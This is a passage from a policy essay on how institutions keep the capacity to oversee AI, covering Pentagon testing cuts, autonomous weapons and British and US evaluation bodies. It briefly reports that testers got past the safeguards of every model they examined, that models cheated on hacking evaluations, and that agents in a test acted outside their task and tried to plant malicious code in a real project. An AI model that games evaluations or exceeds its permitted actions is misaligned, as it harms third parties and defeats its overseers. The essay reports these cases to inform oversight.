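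Despite a direct order and a deadline, the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude more than six months later. An institution avoids this dependence while it refuses AI. One that deploys AI can limit the dependence by keeping records in a format it controls and enough staff to work without the system for a while, though the extra staff reduce the expected savings. It can also choose a model that it runs itself. Colorado's data had to stay inside the agency's secure environment, so Magesh and colleagues used models that anyone may download and adapt. A supplier cannot remotely withdraw or change such a model, but the agency needs engineers to maintain it.

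### What people learn only by using a system

Real use can also reveal things that a test misses. The Los Angeles experiment put a suggestion beside every question, so it could not show whether caseworkers would consult a chatbot in their daily work. A 14-week pilot in the city could show this, and caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Natalie Buda Smith, who directs digital strategy at the Library of Congress, told the October conference that rolling out a new tool often exposes ways staff need to communicate and work together better.

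In the Colorado trial, the questionnaires that officials wrote without AI were better than those the agency had actually sent in the same cases. The officials may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a study. Either way, an agency that compared the AI-assisted questionnaires only with its old ones would have credited the tool with an improvement that mostly had other causes. A quiet trial also can't show how tired staff with a backlog would use the drafts, and Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing such tools in stages and continuing to evaluate them.

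Learning from live use can harm the public. In 2013, Michigan began using a system to detect unemployment fraud. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Testing the system on past cases with known outcomes might have exposed the problem before it harmed anyone.

### Whether users judge AI better than non-users

The evidence that using AI makes people better judges of it is weak. In Los Angeles, caseworkers who said they often used chatbots answered only slightly more questions correctly than those who did not. The caseworkers were also no more selective about the chatbot's suggestions at the end of 45 questions than at the beginning. All eight Colorado officials called their tool useful and half thought it saved them time, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers saw no overall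 improvement in quality.

Some users did judge correctly. Two of the Colorado officials said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. The child-protection teams also seem to have known when to depart from the score. But two officials are a very small sample, and Grimon and Mills did not compare workers who were used to the algorithm with workers who had never seen it. None of these experiments compared how many planted faults users and non-users could find.

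### Uses that build knowledge and uses that replace it

Staff are most likely to learn how a system fails if they write down their own answer before they see the system's, and later find out which was right. A benefits office could do this for one claim in 20 and use the disagreements as test cases for the next version or for a rival product. Staff can also learn by trying deliberately awkward cases on the system. Both methods take time that a manager may have promised to save by buying the system.

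People also have to keep practising without AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes regular checks with the AI off, using cases comparable to those people handle with its help. People tend to get more help with hard cases, so without this matching, the effects of difficulty could be mistaken for effects of the help. The British Society of Echocardiography warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* that people who don't have to stay actively engaged with an AI system can come to rely on it too much, and are then more likely to make errors than people who consistently step in.

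Using AI mainly replaces staff knowledge when staff see only a finished answer and never learn whether it was right. A State Department official estimates that its chatbot saves staff about two hours a week. That may well be worthwhile, but staff learn little about how the model goes wrong by saving time on a draft. They would learn even less from agents that do the work and report back, as Rojas suggested, unless someone regularly read the underlying cases. The risk is greater when staff use AI for oversight itself. If a regulator's staff read an AI summary of a company's safety file instead of the file, they get through more files but lose practice at spotting what the company has left out.

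## Treat armed forces as a separate case

An armed force that refuses AI may still have to fight an opponent that uses it or operate beside an ally that does, whereas a benefits office that refuses AI can keep it out of most of its own decisions. The armed force then has to judge systems it did not choose and may never have seen. If refusal weakens an institution's judgement, the damage would probably be worst in a military, where misjudging an opponent's system can get people killed.

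### The argument against abstaining

An army may decide not to field drones that select and attack targets without a human decision. It still has to work out how an opponent's drones find their targets, whether smoke or decoys confuse them, and how well they fly under jamming. If an ally brings such drones to a joint operation, the army's officers need to know whether the drones will recognise its vehicles as friendly and who can call off an attack. The government may also reverse that decision during a war, and officers would then have weeks to approve a weapon that nobody in the force had tried.

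Units that use such drones learn some of this from breakdowns and false alarms. An army that refuses to use them would have to rely more on intelligence reports, manufacturers' claims and whatever its allies chose to share, and allies may share less with a partner that has nothing to offer in return.

The US government makes a stronger version of the argument. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued a strategy for "dominance" in military AI. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "speed wins" and that commanders should treat speed of learning and rate of adoption as decisive. He accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In other words, he would rather field systems that don't fully do what their users intend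 than field them late.

Hegseth treats adoption as the way a force learns. But he was comparing fast adoption with slow adoption, and did not address how well a force would do if it tested AI intensively and fielded none. He was also arguing about how to win wars, and a force might win with systems it oversees badly.

GAO, the federal auditor, instead treated opponents' AI as a reason to strengthen oversight. In 2023 it told senators that the Pentagon especially needed guidance on buying AI because the country would face opponents equipped with it, HSToday reported.

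### How a force can study what it does not field

An armed force can learn a lot about a weapon by testing it, practising against it and researching defences. From the late 1970s until 1988, a secret US Air Force squadron in Nevada flew Soviet-designed MiG fighters in mock combat against American pilots. The Air Force did not intend to use MiGs in war, but it wanted its pilots to learn how the aircraft handled before they faced one in real combat.

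This worked partly because the American pilots already flew fighters and knew what to look for. A captured MiG also remained a good guide to the others, whereas an opponent that loses a drone can change the software on the rest. An army that examined a captured drone in March might find that the others behaved differently in April. It would have to keep obtaining new examples, or build a stand-in and keep revising it as reports came in.

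Fielding a weapon doesn't automatically solve this problem. Most armed forces are at peace most of the time, so a unit equipped with AI-guided drones mainly flies them on training ranges, against colleagues playing the enemy. An abstaining force could run much the same exercise with borrowed drones. Neither force would face an opponent who was trying hard to defeat the system and changing methods every few weeks, as Russian and Ukrainian drone units have done. A country at peace might learn more about how such opponents adapt by sending engineers to Ukraine than by buying drones for its own brigades.

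Fielding a weapon does spread knowledge of it more widely. A research team of 30 might know every weakness of a drone while the infantry knows none. Cohen and Levinthal's advice to expose a broad range of staff to outside knowledge applies here, since soldiers under attack can't wait for an expert. Regular exercises with ordinary units would also spread the knowledge, but commanders short of training time may drop exercises against a weapon that their own force doesn't use.

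Nobody appears to have measured how much of its capacity to oversee AI a force loses by not deploying it. A test could compare two allied forces of similar size, one that has fielded autonomous drones and one that has only studied them. Before a joint exercise with a drone new to both, officers from each force would write down when they expected it to fail. If officers from the abstaining force predicted the failures about as well as their counterparts, their research would have made up for the missing practice.

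### What the autonomous weapons debate adds

Restrictions on weapons differ in how much study they allow. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked countries to pause the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. An armed force that stopped testing would give up a main way of learning about weapons that less scrupulous opponents might use. Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, by contrast, may keep the few mines they need to develop ways of finding and clearing them and to train people to do it.

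A similar exception for autonomous weapons would preserve more knowledge, but it would raise the same doubts about intent as defensive work on biological weapons did. Those doubts would be harder to settle for software because a government can copy it from a test system into a weapon and leave little for an inspector to find.

New Zealand tries to combine opposition to autonomous weapons with continued research on AI. Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) records a committee decision on the country's position, which the government reaffirmed in 2024. The government seeks binding international prohibitions and regulation, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A minister said in a statement published by Inside Government that the policy was compatible with the country's security interests, including its forces' ability to work with those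 of key partners.

The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) told someone who had asked for its policies that it was not using AI operationally but was trying out AI tools for research. This comes close to studying AI without deploying it, although the force did not describe its position as a refusal and may have just been slow to adopt. The minister's confidence about working with partners is also a prediction. Testing whether New Zealand's officers could judge an ally's autonomous weapon would take a joint operation or a demanding exercise.

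Military lawyers could lose practice as well. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether a new weapon would be legal to use. A force that never acquires autonomous weapons makes this judgement less often, and its lawyers might struggle to advise on an ally's. But the protocol covers the study of a weapon as well as its acquisition, so a serious research programme could give the lawyers real cases to work on.

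An abstaining force can't count on a treaty to remove the danger soon. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including New Zealand, Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Either could do so alone because the forum decides by consensus. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that states were content just to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

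Even a successful treaty would need people who understand the technology. The same drone might wait for a human's order in one version of its software and attack by itself in another. Governments that want a ban would therefore have to employ experts who could tell the difference, and they have as much reason as the weapons' supporters to pay for research.

### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has used AI widely, unlike a force that abstains. It began Maven, its image-analysis programme, in 2017, and by February 2026 it had counted 378 uses of AI. It also uses AI to help write the reports that Congress requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's AI office, said this had greatly reduced the time they take, according to Fortune (2026). If using AI were enough to build oversight capacity, the department should have a lot of it.

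GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives reasons for doubt. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department also expects this approach to speed adoption, because it thinks soldiers will use systems they trust. A central AI office sets policy, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the central office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The military services have their own overseers, so the Pentagon had more than three people working on the subject. But those overseers need someone to write common guidance and share what others have learned,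 and the central office had too few staff to do this.

A working council was supposed to help with this, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI's risks. At least the second of these was oversight work, so some oversight continued while the council was idle. But four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting information about other services' practices while setting up their own oversight.

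The council still has no charter to define its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again. In its 2022 Responsible AI plan, the Department of Defense had told the council to adopt one. Of the plan's 64 lines of work, 29 remained unfinished in April 2026. That number is hard to interpret, because an unfinished item could be a minor document or an important safeguard. Still, the department had more than three years to finish the plan, and its use of AI was expanding throughout.

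In the summer of 2025, GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected someone to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four had identified no operational risks, and four reported no requirements that matched the department's own Responsible AI principles, but nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Ten systems can't represent 378, and some of the ten may have been at an early stage. The three that did not know about monitoring are the most troubling, because someone should settle that question before a system goes into use.

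An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Using the models for a long time would not have provided that information.

### The cuts to weapons testing

The Pentagon also lost people who check weapons of every kind. In 1983 Congress created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its staff review tests run by others and do not use the weapons in combat, so the office is a good example of oversight capacity that doesn't depend on deployment.

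On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, supported by 15 military personnel, and to end its contractor support within a week. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. Hegseth thought these functions slowed the delivery of the best weapons to the troops, and he expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

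The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office regained some posts within months. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) for the parts of the office that remained.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
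|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The other 37 posts that existed in May 2025 apparently disappeared. Cyber assessment recovered almost completely, while land warfare kept about a quarter of its posts. The department evidently protected some kinds of expertise more than others.

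AI testing was not among the protected fields. The office abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate's acting head had been a sponsor of *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a research project on how to test weapons that use AI. Some of this work continued elsewhere. In September 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) issued a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, mainly for independent government test teams. A guidebook preserves part of what experts know, but someone still has to notice when a test team misapplies it.

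The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. There were about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. If the list had stayed the same length, there would have been nearly six per post. These ratios are rough, because the count of posts includes administrative staff and leaves out military personnel.

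The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, unfamiliar kinds of programmes, or both. They named electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's signals, as one gap in expertise. For example, an officer who has spent years on ships and then takes over a jamming system could check that the testers followed their plan, but might not notice that the test was too easy for the jammer. This is a direct loss of oversight capacity, and it happened even though the armed services kept using electronic warfare equipment as before.

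Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract support stopped, because a contractor held the records. They had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track route for new weapons, though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them. Officers worried that the services might use the route to avoid some tests.

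GAO relied a good deal on what these officers told it, and they have an interest in replacing the many colleagues they lost. No one has confirmed that a faulty weapon reached the troops because of the cuts, but that is only slightly reassuring, since a weakened testing office is less likely to find such a weapon. Outsiders have also lost a way of checking, because the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to a letter of complaint from Senator Warren's office (2026).

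### Why oversight weakened in a department that used AI

Hegseth made his case for the cuts in November 2025, when he told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon that arrives two years late can also lead to deaths, and some tests may add more delay than safety. GAO itself found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But judging that trade-off requires an estimate of the harm that testing prevents. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in August 2026 that the department had supplied no analysis to justify it. The office had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on the effects.

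The Pentagon had trouble overseeing AI before the general workforce cuts of 2025. GAO (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. The DoD Inspector General reported in 2024 that basic policy documents defining the AI office's role were still drafts. In 2025, the department eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts, roughly a tenth of the total, and had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical staff were leaving the AI office while AI was a government priority.

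Use of AI may have contributed to the weakness indirectly. The department moved its AI office under Michael in August 2025 to drive adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Officials gave the resulting restructuring as the reason for leaving the Responsible AI posts empty. A leader who believes that speed wins is likely to buy more AI and to be impatient with the people who test it, so heavy use and thin oversight could share a cause, as they may have in civilian agencies.

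The Pentagon's experience is strong evidence that deploying AI does not by itself give an institution the capacity to oversee it. After years of using AI, the department still had not filled most of its Responsible AI posts, and it had assigned some weapons to testers who did not know the field.

The Pentagon would probably have lost most of the same testers even if it had refused AI. Hegseth cited cost and speed as reasons for the testing cuts, which affected people who oversaw ships and aircraft as well as those who dealt with new technology. Without AI, the Pentagon might also never have created the ten Responsible AI posts, because it set up that programme to support its own use of AI. A force that refused AI would need another reason to employ such people. An opponent's AI could be that reason if the force's leaders took the threat seriously enough to pay for the research.

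## Choose ways to learn without deploying

A school district, benefits office or armed force that refuses AI needs a reason to employ people who understand it and enough work to keep them in practice. A government can set up a body that tests AI for everyone. An agency can also try a system on old cases, supervise a company's trial, lend staff to an office that uses AI, borrow experts, or make companies report failures. Britain and the United States have tried most of these, and their experience is good evidence of what people can learn without deployment. But because both countries were also deploying AI widely, it is weak evidence of whether an institution that refused AI would keep paying for the work.

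### Britain's testing institute

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems without having to use them for public services. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI was developing faster than even they had expected. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government backing. In October 2026 the Chancellor promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

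The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 per technical employee, several times what the institute pays most of them. The rest has to cover other staff, computing and grants to outside researchers. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. An agency that budgeted only for testers' salaries would therefore get a much weaker team. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

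By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and found a way around the safeguards of every one, though doing so took much longer than it once had (MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025)). The following spring, its staff needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, while CISA, the US cyber agency, waited about nine weeks to get full access to it.

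The testers did not need to run a public service with AI to learn any of this. Someone who spends every day trying to break a chatbot probably learns more about its weaknesses than an official who uses it to draft letters. So the argument that refusal weakens oversight would not apply to the institute, even if the rest of the government used no AI. But many of its staff already knew a good deal from working at AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies. An institution starting with its existing staff would need longer to learn the same things.

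Test results can also mislead. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of their hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in a way the testers did not intend may score highly without having the skill they wanted to measure, so testers have to read records of what the model did as well as its score.

That month the institute also learned that a test can endanger people outside it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a hacking exercise took action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. To find out what the agents could do, the testers had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt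 caused no real-world harm. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it was able to resume most of its work about two months later. An agency that refuses AI for fear of harm should take similar precautions when testing it, and a small team would do well to start with tests that need no internet connection.

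### Testing with the companies' consent

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models, often before release, but they do not tell its researchers how they trained the models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make American systems secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second model in a month that it had not submitted (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Trump administration then withdrew its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption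 at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute had the same staff, money and computers throughout, but they could not replace the missing models.

An agency that has no agreement with any developer can still train its staff on open-weight models, which anyone may download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an agency can also use them to learn roughly what the best models could do half a year ago. Open-weight models won't help much when the agency has to judge a particular new product.

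An institution with the legal power to demand models would depend less on companies' consent. In October the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and make them test their models. Smith objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays some of them. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar argument in December when he rejected a law requiring independent tests (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

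Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU, which has a much broader AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. Other European laws may explain part of the gap, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of compulsory testing. But they suggest that a country can regulate AI fairly heavily and still receive most models on time. The risk that worries Reynolds is real, but it looks like a reason to draft the power carefully rather than do without it.

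### The smaller American centre

The US government has an AI evaluation body in the Commerce Department. In 2026, the administration changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Before the renaming, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put its full-time staff at 20 to 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The think tank wants Congress to give the center $50–100 million a year. The New York Times expected the center to receive about $10 million in 2026.

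The centre has agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, to test models and do joint research. It has others with foreign governments, including Britain's, on standards and staff exchanges. Like the British institute, it relies on companies' cooperation. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but companies may decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The American centre has one advantage because most leading developers are American and the White House wanted its own government to test their models first.

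Its independence is less secure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Working close to the president may help officials get their findings acted on, but a state benefits office or a school district cannot learn from results it does not see. The British institute also keeps much of its research private. An institution that refuses AI and plans to rely on a central body should therefore find out beforehand which results it would receive.

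### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have begun to let in private assessors. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other outside evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

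OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor with this kind of access can examine internal evidence that a test of the finished model would miss, but readers may not be able to check the assessor's conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

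The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because a bank must admit its examiners by law, while these assessors depend on an agreement with the company. Working on-site doesn't guarantee good oversight either. JPMorgan's main supervisor had examiners at the bank when the supervisor failed to question the sudden fall in measured risk. A public body can read the assessors' reports for free, but it can't choose what they investigate, and its own staff get no practice from the assessors' work.

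### What a central test misses

The main objection to relying on a central evaluation body, and a good one, is that its tests don't cover what a particular office needs to know. It tests models for dangers that concern the whole country, such as help with weapons or hacking. A benefits office needs to know whether a model confuses two kinds of disability payment, and the people who test for hacking probably don't know enough about benefits to find out. Even if they did, laboratory results would not show how caseworkers use the model on a busy afternoon.

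Diplomacy is one field that central testing mostly doesn't cover. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened the titles and abstracts of almost 80,000 papers and found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Their search could have missed papers with uninformative abstracts, and governments may keep their own tests secret. Even so, a foreign ministry that waited for others to publish suitable tests would have very few to use.

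A central body could not make up for this by testing every agency's systems itself. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025. If two people needed a month to examine each one, a team of 25 doing nothing else would take about three years, and suppliers would have updated many of the systems by then. Two person-months per system is only a guess, but halving it would still leave a year and a half of work.

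Agencies therefore have to do some testing themselves. Pozniak and Sania suggest dividing foreign-policy work into limited tasks that someone can evaluate separately, and having people combine the results. An official can check whether an AI summary of a treaty leaves out an obligation, but people may dispute for decades whether a negotiating position was wise. Most decisions in a benefits office are closer to the treaty summary, so they are suitable for a trial on past cases.

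### Trials on past cases

In a trial on past cases, staff give a system only the information that was available when each case arrived, then compare its answer with the correct one. They learn what kinds of mistakes the system makes on their own cases without affecting any claimant.

Preparing the answers takes the most work. Old decisions contain mistakes, so experienced staff should check them before treating them as correct. At half an hour a claim, checking 2,000 claims would take 1,000 hours, or six to seven months of one person's time. The office also needs a secure place to run the system.

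A large trial can still include too few of the people most at risk. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 claims come from a minority group, and the system wrongly flags eight of them as fraudulent. The true rate for that group could plausibly be between 4 and 15 per cent. With 1,000 claims from the group and 80 wrong flags, the range would narrow to about 6 to 10 per cent. The office should therefore include extra cases from small groups instead of drawing all cases at random.

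The records may also be missing outcomes, since an office knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigated it. If investigators mostly chose claims from one neighbourhood, a system that flags the same neighbourhood will look accurate, and nobody will know how much fraud it missed elsewhere. Investigating a small random sample of new claims would help the office estimate this. If the office has published its old decisions, a model may have been trained on them, so recent unpublished cases make a fairer test. The office can also run the system on new claims without showing its answers to the people deciding them, which tests it under current rules.

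Trials like these partly answer the objection to central testing, because the agency chooses tasks from its own work. They can also reveal some of the ways people misuse AI. The Los Angeles experiment measured how caseworkers responded to wrong suggestions without putting any applicant's benefits at risk. A benefits office could do the same with old claims, planting errors in the suggestions and giving staff a realistic time limit.

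But an afternoon's exercise can't reproduce months of routine use. To learn about long-term use without deploying AI, an institution has to learn from someone else's deployment.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulator can observe a deployment through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a company's product. The company applies to take part and agrees limits with the regulator, such as the number of customers, the length of the trial and the conditions for ending it early. The company then offers the product to real people and reports what happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first sandboxes in 2016, for new financial products.

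Regulators can learn how a product fails in use while few people depend on it. They can also question the company's engineers and set conditions without buying or running anything. This works much better for a regulator that has refused AI in its own offices than for a school district, which has no authority over AI companies and would have to observe someone else's trial.

Each company in the sandbox takes up staff time, and the regulator may have to give up some of its power to punish. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the regulator can't fine a company for breaking the Act during the trial if the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith.

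Companies choose whether to apply to a sandbox, so the worst products may never enter one, and the products that do enter will probably get unusual care from their makers. Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a trial with 500 customers has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 customers.

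A sandbox's purpose also affects what the regulator learns. The British government is considering one for AI agents that defend computer networks, and HM Treasury describes its aim as supporting deployment. Officials who have helped a company bring a product to market may be reluctant to find fault with it later. Assigning one staff member solely to record failures would be a cheap precaution.

### Staff exchanges and pay

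A benefits office that refuses AI could send a caseworker to work for six months in an office that uses it. Because she would already know benefits law, she could concentrate on which mistakes her hosts had learned to expect, how they dealt with the supplier, and whether staff still read the case files. Few methods that avoid deployment teach as much about daily use. The home office has to cover her work while she is away, and it will gain little if she takes a job with her hosts or returns to a post where nobody asks what she learned.

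Exchanges can also bring experts into government. US agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which can share the cost, and the Pentagon has a similar scheme for company employees. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They would bring up-to-date skills, but someone who expects to return to an AI company should not judge that company's products.

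Conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of this problem by making officials sell their shares, which can cost them a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion.

Pay is an obstacle to recruiting permanent staff too. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 pay limit at $195,200 for most US federal employees and $250,600 for top executives, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. The British institute pays staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000, and some of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there.

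Interesting work and a sense of public duty can evidently make up for a large difference in pay, at least for a few years. They may help a benefits office less, because it can't offer its engineers early access to the world's most advanced models. Slow hiring also loses some of the people who are interested. The US Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, about 70 times the number of recruits it later had at work. Many of those people were probably unsuitable or not serious, since expressing interest took almost no effort.

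### Shared pools of experts

Agencies that can't each afford a team could share one. Its members would move from agency to agency, helping each one's staff design tests and question suppliers. The America First Policy Institute wants the American centre to do this as a "technical strike team", though it reports that the centre already struggles with requests from other agencies.

A shared pool of experts gives a small institution access to skills it could not maintain full-time, and the experts can warn one agency about a fault they found at another. But they need time to understand each agency's work, and they may all be busy when a serious flaw appears in a widely used model. Each agency should assign at least one employee to work with them throughout, so that it keeps some of their knowledge.

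Sharing methods takes fewer resources than sharing staff. An international network of evaluation bodies, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute. Several of these bodies use Inspect, free testing software that the institute developed. An agency with a competent programmer could use Inspect for its own trials.

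Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest a private pool of testing firms. The institute would help set requirements for the firms, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify those that met them. Government departments could then hire from a list of firms with known skills. This pool could grow faster than a public team, but it could also leave the government with less expertise of its own, as other outsourcing has. If the developer chose and paid the testers, they would face some of the same pressure as Boeing's representatives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff and do not want the institute to lead the deployment of AI in public services.

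### Mandatory disclosure

Governments can require companies to report failures. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Such reports can reveal failures across thousands of users, many more than one agency could observe, and the company bears most of the cost of preparing them.

A useful report has to include how often the system ran as well as how often it failed. The British institute reported both for its July incident, in which agents acted outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. Ten failures in a million runs would call for a different response. The regulator also needs to know what the system was doing, who discovered the problem and whether the company has since changed the model.

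Disclosure fails when companies define an incident narrowly or when nobody competent reads the reports. A regulator without testers has to trust a company's explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute does not want to impose requirements itself. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. That may preserve its good relations with the companies, but another body would have to make them disclose anything they preferred to keep quiet.

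An institution that cannot make law can still require disclosure in its contracts, even if it refuses to buy AI. Every software contract could require the vendor to give notice before any new AI feature goes live and to let the institution keep it switched off. New York's schools would then no longer have to appeal to vendors for this information.

### Comparing the options

The table compares what an institution gains from each option. "Borrowed" means the skill or access belongs to someone else and may disappear when the arrangement ends.

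| Option | Skilled staff | Access to systems | Testing tools | Knowledge of failures in use | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation body | Strong, but in one place | Strong while companies consent | Strong | Limited | Only if a law grants it |
| Resident assessors | Borrowed | Borrowed, but deep | Borrowed | Some, from inside the developer | None |
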